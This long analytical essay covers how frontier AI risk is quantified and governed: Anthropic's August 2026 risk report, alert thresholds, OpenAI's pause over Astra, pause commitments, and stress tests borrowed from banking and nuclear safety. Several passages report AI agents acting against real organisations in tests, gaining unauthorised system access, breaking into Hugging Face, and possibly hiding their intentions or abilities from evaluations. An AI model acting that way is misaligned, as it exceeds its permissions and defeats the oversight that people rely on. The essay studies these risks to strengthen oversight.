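Suppose experts put the yearly probability of a serious AI-assisted attack on a company between 0.1% and 5%, and the loss between $100 million and $10 billion. The expected yearly loss then ranges from $0.1 million (0.001 × $100 million) to $500 million (0.05 × $10 billion), a 5,000-fold difference. Uncertainty about severity accounts for a factor of 100, and uncertainty about probability for a factor of 50.

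Learning the exact severity would therefore leave a 50-fold range, compared with a 100-fold range from learning the exact probability. If the two studies cost the same, the company should probably start with severity, perhaps by examining how far an intruder could spread through its systems and how long recovery would take. The case for starting there is stronger once the company has set a tolerance, here an expected loss of $10 million a year.

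| What the study finds | Remaining range of expected loss | Comparison with the $10 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $0.1 million to $500 million | Undecided |
| The loss would be $200 million | $0.2 million to $10 million | Within the limit |
| The loss would be $10 billion | $10 million to $500 million | At or above the limit |
| The probability is 0.1% | $0.1 million to $10 million | Within the limit |
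| The probability is 5% | $5 million to $500 million | Undecided |

A study of severity could show whether the risk is acceptable. A study of probability could also show that it is acceptable, but even the highest estimate would not show that it is unacceptable.

A single figure would hide this uncertainty. The midpoints of the two ranges are a probability of 2.55% and a loss of $5.05 billion, giving an expected loss of about $129 million. On a logarithmic scale, which is common when a range covers several powers of ten, the midpoints are 0.7% and $1 billion, giving about $7 million. Both methods are defensible, but the first result is far above the limit and the second is below it, so an organisation that reports only one has in effect decided whether the risk is within the limit by choosing an average.

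The 5,000-fold range may be too wide, because it pairs the highest probability with the largest loss, and small incidents are usually more common than large ones. If the 5% applied only to the $100 million loss and the 0.1% only to the $10 billion loss, the expected losses would be $5 million and $10 million, a twofold difference. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate probability for each size of loss. A company might also refuse to accept a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion because it would not survive the loss, even though the expected loss is within its limit.

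### Comparing the estimate with a tolerance

Safety engineers in established industries often sort risks into three bands. They rule out the highest risks whatever the benefit, accept the lowest without further work, and reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Someone has to set the boundaries between these bands. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

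AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are easier to test for than levels of risk, but they leave out how many people would misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how much harm would follow. Two companies with the same threshold could therefore accept very different risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and ways round the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack one.

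The frameworks also tend to judge each hazard separately. A company that accepts any hazard with a yearly probability of catastrophe below 1% could accept five independent hazards at 0.8% each, which together have about a 3.9% chance of causing at least one catastrophe a year (1 − 0.992⁵). Ziosi and colleagues say that developers often leave out the rule for combining risks or do not state it. Combining risks is harder when the harms differ in kind, such as financial losses and privacy violations, but a company can still combine the probabilities of harms it has called catastrophic.

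### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report is one of the most detailed public examples of a developer rating its own risks. The 186-page report was published on 14 August and had a cut-off date of 15 July for the models it covered. Anthropic rated four hazards "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Hazard | August rating | Change since February | Main reason |
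|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Raised from "very low" | Security incidents and added uncertainty |
| Automated research | Low | Less confidence | Tests no longer register improvement |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Low | February's "very low" revised to "low" in hindsight | An eleven-month gap in misuse filters |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Same rating | Substantial uncertainty |

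The misalignment rating covers the risk that a model deliberately damages or tampers with an organisation's work, for example by altering safety research. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the company calculates it, in principle, as

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

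Anthropic applies this to several kinds of misalignment, including pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. It gives its judgements in words in the section titles of its report.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
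| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Risk is low | Not rated separately |

Anthropic gives four arguments that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judges that each argument alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several such arguments can together support "very unlikely", but only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

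Suppose each of four checks has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that the model can hide its intentions well enough to defeat all four, the chance that they all miss the problem rises to about 11%. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities of this kind. As thezvi reports, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. An assessor should spend more time examining that claim than counting the arguments that rest on it.

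### Why Anthropic raised the misalignment rating

Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including the AISI test in July in which agents acted against real people and organisations. According to ai.rud.is, this happened in ten of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. In all these cases, the testers intentionally ran the models without their cyber safeguards.

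Anthropic nevertheless maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", a passage that thezvi quotes and disputes. It chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is reasonable because uncertainty can raise an expected loss even when the central estimate stays the same. In the earlier example the central estimate was $7 million, but if every value within the two ranges is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $27 million, because the worst outcomes are so much larger than the rest.

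The ratings are still hard to reconcile. Thezvi points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating should have been at least "low" even before accounting for the incidents. Numerical estimates would have made this inconsistency easier to notice.

Outsiders did little to check the misalignment rating before publication. METR published its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), two months later. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

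### Model 2 and the rating for automated research

The August report also revealed an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work, but says the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

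Model 2 matters most for the rating on automated research. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its models could not yet replace its entire research staff. But it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Ai.rud.is describes the rating as unchanged, although METR had described February's report as claiming a "very low" risk. If METR is right, both the risk rating and the uncertainty rose.

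Anthropic's newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

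Model 2 is 22 points short of the 85% mark. It scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview and 12.5 higher than Mythos 5, so two or three more gains of this size would close the gap. Nobody knows whether 85% is the right mark, and a model that can explain a past problem may still be poor at choosing what to study next. On Anthropic's broader index of benchmarks, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi estimates as about a month of progress. The two measures differ considerably on how close the company is to automating its research.

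Anthropic also considered whether AI was speeding up research in other fields. Thezvi reports that its estimate for robotics, an acceleration of about 10%, came from one interviewee. The most serious version of the hazard is AI speeding up its own development, which Anthropic describes as a gain equivalent to between a thousand and ten billion times the computing power within a year. Anthropic says it has no consensus on how likely such impacts are, but calls them "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all research. A rating of "low" therefore depends almost entirely on the argument that AI cannot yet do nearly all research.

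METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to be crossed before the danger arrives. So a reader can't infer from a "low" rating that no warning sign has appeared.

### What a verbal rating commits a company to

A verbal rating can be informative if the company has defined the word. In its guidance on aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration uses "extremely improbable" for a failure with about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%. A 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI would alarm most people, so a reader can't rely on another field's definition.

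Thezvi, who would lean towards "medium" for misalignment, notes that Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium". Without definitions, readers cannot tell whether the two disagree about the probability or only about the word. Anthropic said in February that its risk reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but ratings without numerical definitions do not quantify it.

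The labels also make it hard to see how fast the risk is growing. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August the rating for misalignment was "low". The risk clearly rose over those six months, but the labels don't show whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

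A change of rating also does not oblige Anthropic to do anything in particular. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly after raising its misalignment rating. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi calls the policy behind the reports "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Its firmer parts include publishing the reports and requiring senior approval for large capability advances, so the ratings mainly inform decision-makers.

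An assessor can make a rating more useful by asking the company what range of yearly probabilities and what size of harm it represents, and what the company would do if the rating rose to "medium". The company could also forecast smaller events, such as how many times its monitors will catch a model breaking a rule in the next six months. Nobody can check a forecast of a rare catastrophe after six months, but a company that repeatedly underestimates minor incidents probably underestimates larger ones too. Anthropic set a good precedent when it revised its February rating for biological weapons after finding the filter gap, because the revision left a public record that the earlier rating was too low.

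### The charge of overconfidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to more than the choice of words in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They argue that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those and then treat everything else as negligible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay as its authors' own view.

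Collman and colleagues add missing words to the companies' own sentences. Where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models, they insert "we believe". Where Google DeepMind referred to models that pose severe risks, they insert "we assess to". The additions separate what a company measured from what is true, since tests can miss a model's dangerous abilities. Collman and colleagues say that none of the five frameworks adequately allows for such misses.

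Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. In the same document, it promised a compelling case that no substantial threat had gone unevaluated. They argue that a poorly understood danger should add to the estimated risk. A company could justify leaving it out by arguing that its probability is below some stated figure, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the danger well enough.

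Part of this criticism is out of date. The August report has separate terms for misalignment that Anthropic does not know about, and lists ways in which its claims could be wrong, including models that recognise tests more often than the company believes. But its argument still depends on a list of eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Thezvi objects that explaining how a company has dealt with eight dangers it thought of is little guide to the next one. Offensive hacking is not one of the report's four main hazards, as ai.rud.is observes, yet hacking incidents did most to change the misalignment rating.

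Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical estimates of the total risk, including from dangers nobody has identified, "even if that number is itself a guess". They point to NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They also predict that honest figures would show the risk to be unacceptable. That prediction reflects their belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but the case for publishing numbers does not depend on that belief.

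The main objection to numbers is that they can mislead. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A company could also choose a reassuring figure that nobody can disprove. These are good reasons to publish a range and explain it, but not to use words instead, because a verbal rating conceals the same guess. As with the choice of a plan, others can challenge the figure only if the company states it. Collman and colleagues expect critics to call the companies' numbers wrong, and say that drawing such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing them.

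An organisation can make a rough allowance for dangers it has not thought of. Suppose three of its last ten serious incidents did not fit any scenario on its list. If the listed scenarios add up to a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe but account for only seven-tenths of the total, the total is about 0.7% (0.5 ÷ 0.7). This assumes that catastrophes are missing from the list as often as lesser incidents, and they may well be missing more often. With only ten incidents, the true share of unlisted ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which would put the total between roughly 0.5% and 1.4%.

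## Setting triggers that leave time to act

A trigger is an observation that an organisation agrees in advance will require it to act. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, but the new rating did not require the company to do anything differently. In an adaptive pathway, planners set each trigger early enough that they can finish the next measure before the current one fails. AI developers have often written down what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, but they have written much less about how early they would need to start.

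### If-then pairs

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) describes how a company can turn its risk tolerance into two measurable thresholds. One is for a key risk indicator, which is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of biology tasks. The other is for a key control indicator, which is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that the filters stop. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold.

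Suppose a company will tolerate one successful misuse of its model a year and expects 200 serious attempts.

| Chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds | Successes a year without filters | Share of attempts the filters must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 50% |
| 5% | 10 | 90% |
| 20% | 40 | 97.5% |

A more capable model needs stronger filters to stay within the same tolerance. But Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks. A company may therefore have to treat its safeguards as fixed and limit how capable its models become. If the filters in the example can stop at most 90% of attempts, the company can accept a model with a 5% success rate but not one with a 20% rate, which would lead to four successful attempts a year. Campos and colleagues say the company must then pause development until its controls are good enough.

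The pair is only as reliable as the risk model that connects the two numbers, and risk models for AI are still weak. Published frameworks can also fall well short of a measurable pair. Stelling and colleagues gave one company 25% for defining its risk thresholds, partly because it listed kinds of benchmark without the scores that would count as dangerous. Anthropic has moved away from fixed pairs, explaining in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, and concedes that two developers may disagree about what makes such an argument good enough.

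### Google DeepMind's levels and alerts

Google DeepMind builds its policy around critical capability levels, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026) that these should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. Google has set tracked levels for weapons and misalignment, but not yet for cyberattacks.

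Google sets an alert threshold below a critical level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the two levels its "safety buffer" and may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually consists of new safeguards. If the model still looks far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, Google may instead change the threshold. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company relax a threshold after a model has reached it. An assessor should ask for a record of every such change and the reasons for it.

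Google does not publish the size of its buffers. It also says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. That leaves little time to build safeguards that take long to put in place. For its two levels on AI research, Google recommends security that could involve isolating the weights and hardening its infrastructure. A model reaches the lower level once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially. Google can observe this only after the acceleration, when the weights it wants to protect already exist.

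The framework also allows some work to continue before every safeguard is ready. Google requires protection against misuse before it releases a model outside the company, but not before it develops the model further. Further development does require adequate security for the model's weights, which Google can judge by comparing it with the security other companies give similar models.

### How early the alarm must sound

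A company can calculate how large its buffer should be if it has four estimates:

- D, the number of months in which the model's measured ability doubles
- L, the lead time, or the months needed to put the safeguards in place after the decision to do so
- E, the months between tests
- u, the factor by which tests understate what the model can really do.

In the worst case, the model passes the alert level just after a test. The company finds out E months later and then needs another L months to build the safeguards. Meanwhile the model's ability keeps growing, by a factor of 2^((L + E)/D). Its real ability was also already u times what the tests showed. The safeguards will be ready in time only if

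alert × u × 2^((L + E)/D) ≤ threshold

so the highest safe place for the alert is

alert = threshold / (u × 2^((L + E)/D))

With L = 6, E = 2, u = 2 and D = 4, ability doubles twice during the eight months, a factor of four. Allowing for understatement raises the factor to eight, so the alert belongs at one eighth of the threshold. If ability doubles every two months instead, it doubles four times and the alert belongs at one thirty-second of the threshold. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical threshold of a 40-hour time horizon, meaning that a model completes tasks of that length half the time.

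| D | L | E | u | Alert as a share of the threshold | Alert for a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1/32 | 1.25 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/16 | 2.5 hours |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1/23 | 1.8 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 5 hours |

If progress doubles in speed, a company can keep the same alert threshold only by halving both its lead time and the interval between tests. Shortening the lead time helps most in this example. Much of that work, such as designing an isolation system or agreeing a contract, can start before any alarm.

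If the estimate of D is out of date, safeguards can arrive too late. Suppose the company sets its alert at 5 hours because it expects ability to double every four months, but it starts doubling every two. When the measured horizon passes 5 hours, the real one is already 10 hours, and it reaches the 40-hour threshold four months later. The safeguards arrive six to eight months after the alert, depending on when the next test falls, so the model spends two to four months over the threshold without them.

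Uncertainty about the pace of progress also has a large effect on where an alert belongs. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a company with a doubling time of four months sped up by those factors, it would need to set its alert at 1/28 of the threshold, with a range from 1/16 to 1/97. This is only an illustration, because METR's figure comes from an index of benchmarks rather than a time horizon. A cautious company would plan for the fast end of the range.

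### Where the formula fails

The formula needs a scale on which doubling makes sense, such as a time horizon, which can double from 20 hours to 40. A benchmark score of 60% cannot double. Many capability thresholds are verbal descriptions with no scale, so the company has to choose a measurable substitute and justify it. The formula also treats u as known and constant, although a model that recognises tests might hide more of its ability as it improves. It makes no separate allowance for argument, so if executives take six weeks to accept a test result, L should include those weeks.

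The most serious problem is that progress may jump. With the alert at one eighth of the threshold and u = 2, a model just under the alert has a quarter of the ability that the threshold describes. If the next model is four times as able, it reaches the threshold and the company gets no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest simulated network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, which suggests that such jumps can happen, at least as tests measure them.

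A company can partly protect itself by testing unfinished versions of a model during training, which shortens E, or by building safeguards before it needs them, which shortens L. It can also stop making its models more capable while it builds the safeguards. Suppose the company with a two-month doubling time halts all growth in ability as soon as a test triggers the alert. Ability then grows only in the two months before that test, and the alert can sit at a quarter of the threshold instead of one thirty-second. A credible promise to pause therefore lets a company set its alert much closer to the threshold. A company that withdraws the promise has to lower its alert or have its safeguards ready in advance.

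An alert at one thirty-second of the threshold will go off for models that are far from dangerous, and staff may learn to ignore it. The company could use this early alert to start design work and reserve expensive measures for a later one.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI had to act with almost no lead time in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert advice.

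A model meets the threshold if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal, as described earlier. OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended they must be, so a single test score cannot determine whether a model meets the threshold.

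| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After an incident in July | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced the "cannot rule out" finding and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many smaller workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
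| 1 September | Concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI had already strengthened its security in response to the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for model weights and monitoring of all work in which Astra used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

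The "cannot rule out" rule worked well in one respect, because it led OpenAI to act 25 days before it confirmed its suspicion. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those days running unprotected workloads with a model that could break into well-defended systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

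But the warning came when Astra might already have crossed the threshold, so the pause had to make up for the missing lead time. OpenAI had an earlier signal, since it had treated its models as High, the level below Critical, from February, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It strengthened its safeguards for users with each later release, but six months on its research systems were still not ready for a Critical model, which is why so much internal work stopped. An assessor who looked only at the safeguards on released products would have missed this gap.

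OpenAI also decided for itself when the new safeguards were sufficient. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have led it to hold the model back. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

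### Rules that lag behind practice

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before it had a model like Astra. On 18 August it announced it would change the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, appears to still be the latest as of early December 2026. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement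 learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to make this a formal rule.

By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates that decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

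OpenAI therefore seems to act earlier than its main published policy implies. That is better than acting later, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has followed a rule it has not yet published. Decisions that depend on researchers raising concerns also depend on managers listening to them, which may not happen next time.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, arguing that less careful rivals might take the lead if it paused. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what every developer does, and that a company that stopped alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to plan for. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies also say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow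 down alone, and ask the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

Whether a pause by one company lowers total risk depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose one careful developer creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and two careless developers each create an independent 4% chance.

| What happens | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| All three continue | 8.8% |
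| The careful one pauses and its rivals do not change | 7.8% |
| It pauses and its rivals become more dangerous, at 5% each | 9.8% |
| It pauses and its rivals race less, at 3% each | 5.9% |

Anthropic fears the third outcome. Critics think the fourth is at least as plausible, because Anthropic's pace gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Thezvi makes this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic hopes that staying at the frontier will draw the industry towards better practices, but Thezvi argues that it also draws others into the race to superintelligence, and that the best current practices are still inadequate. Nobody has measured how rivals would react, so both sides rely on judgement. Even in the second row, which makes no assumption about rivals, the pause reduces total risk by only about one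 percentage point.

Anthropic still promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". This is not a trigger, because it describes an intention that nobody could show Anthropic had broken. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismissed an earlier conditional offer to slow down as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

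A government or an outside body could remove the problem by applying the same trigger to every developer, as Anthropic says it would prefer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to go further. Under Lifland's plan, it would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious about a slowdown, and then try to negotiate one internationally. If that failed, it would resume as slowly as possible without losing its lead. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

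### What a six-week delay buys

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

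Lifland estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model behind the estimate probably understates the effect slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company's overall progress slows only a little. In the earlier example with a two-month doubling time, three extra days would move the alert from 1/32 of the threshold to about 1/31.

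The delay helps Anthropic's security team more. The next model's weights will not exist until training begins, so the team gains six weeks to prepare to protect them. The delay doesn't help protect the models Anthropic has already trained, which thieves could steal in the meantime. The two figures measure the time available to protect one model and the time everyone else has to prepare for what such models can do.

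Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic's researchers will wait 14 days after training a new frontier-leading model before using it to develop more capable successors. He proposes that the law require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland modelled both periods, assuming that developers applied them to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
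|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Their result is close to Lifland's but does not independently support it, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and neither delay comes close to that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. If dangerous systems were six model generations away, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

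Outsiders also can do little to check either measure. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog still accepts that the delay probably happened, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

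Stronger evidence could come from inside the company. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has embedded outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could compare the planned and actual training dates and check whether staff used a new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. They could judge the decision to resume only if Anthropic wrote down beforehand what level of security and alignment would be enough.

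## Testing detection and response

A trigger helps only if somebody notices it and acts before the harm occurs. An assessor can test this without knowing how likely the harm is, by finding the point at which the organisation would fail. If a company's staff need three hours to stop a misbehaving AI agent, the company fails against any agent that can do serious damage in two hours. This is true even if no such agent has ever existed, and the company can start shortening its response time now. Banks and nuclear regulators adopted tests of this kind after disasters they had failed to forecast.

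### Reverse stress tests in banking

An ordinary bank stress test starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates how much the bank would lose. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks chose scenarios that turned out to be far too mild. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommended that banks also run reverse stress tests, and Britain's financial regulator required them. In a reverse stress test, the bank defines its own failure, such as running out of cash, and searches for events that could cause it. If any of these events looks too plausible, the bank changes its business.

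Suppose a bank has €60 billion of deposits and €15 billion of cash, and can raise another €2 billion a day by borrowing against its other assets.

| Withdrawals a day | Share of deposits | Days until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| €3 billion | 5% | 15 |
| €5 billion | 8% | 5 |
| €17 billion | 28% | 1 |

The table contains no forecast. A bank can calculate from its own accounts how fast withdrawals would have to be to break it, even if nobody expects a run that fast. Before 2023 few bankers would have worried much about the last row, but on 9 March that year depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day.

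The method is easy to perform badly, because a bank can choose a failure so remote that nobody has to change anything. Banks also rarely publish their results, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the tests work. An assessor should ask what the organisation changed after its last test.

### The European nuclear stress tests

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, whose owner had planned for about 6 metres. The water knocked out most of the plant's power supplies, and three reactors melted down. European governments then asked for a reassessment of every nuclear plant in the EU, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Operators examined their own plants, national regulators checked the results, and experts from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports.

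The regulators told operators to assume that the lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and to work out how long the plant would stay safe at each step, rather than to predict the worst possible wave. Operators had to find their margins, meaning how far conditions could go beyond the design limit before the plant became unsafe. They also had to look for cliff edges, where a slight worsening causes a sudden loss of safety, such as water rising just above a dike and flooding the generators, or batteries running flat during a long power cut.

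The European Commission reported in October 2012 that safety standards were generally high but that nearly all the nuclear plants needed improvements. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or the main source of cooling. At 81 of the 145 reactors, emergency equipment was not stored in a place that was both protected from disasters and quick to reach. The Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion.

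Finding these weaknesses did not require forecasting the next earthquake. But it still mattered that 54 reactors also lacked an earthquake risk calculation that met current standards, because a plant that can withstand twice its design limit is safe only if its designers chose a sensible limit.

An AI company can remove its own defences one at a time in the same way. In the invented example below, an agent that has left its test environment would need 30 hours to reach customers' data.

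| What has failed | Staff see the alert after | Time to decide | Time to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 46 minutes |
| Automatic stop control | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Stop control and weekend paging | 63 hours | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 65.5 hours |

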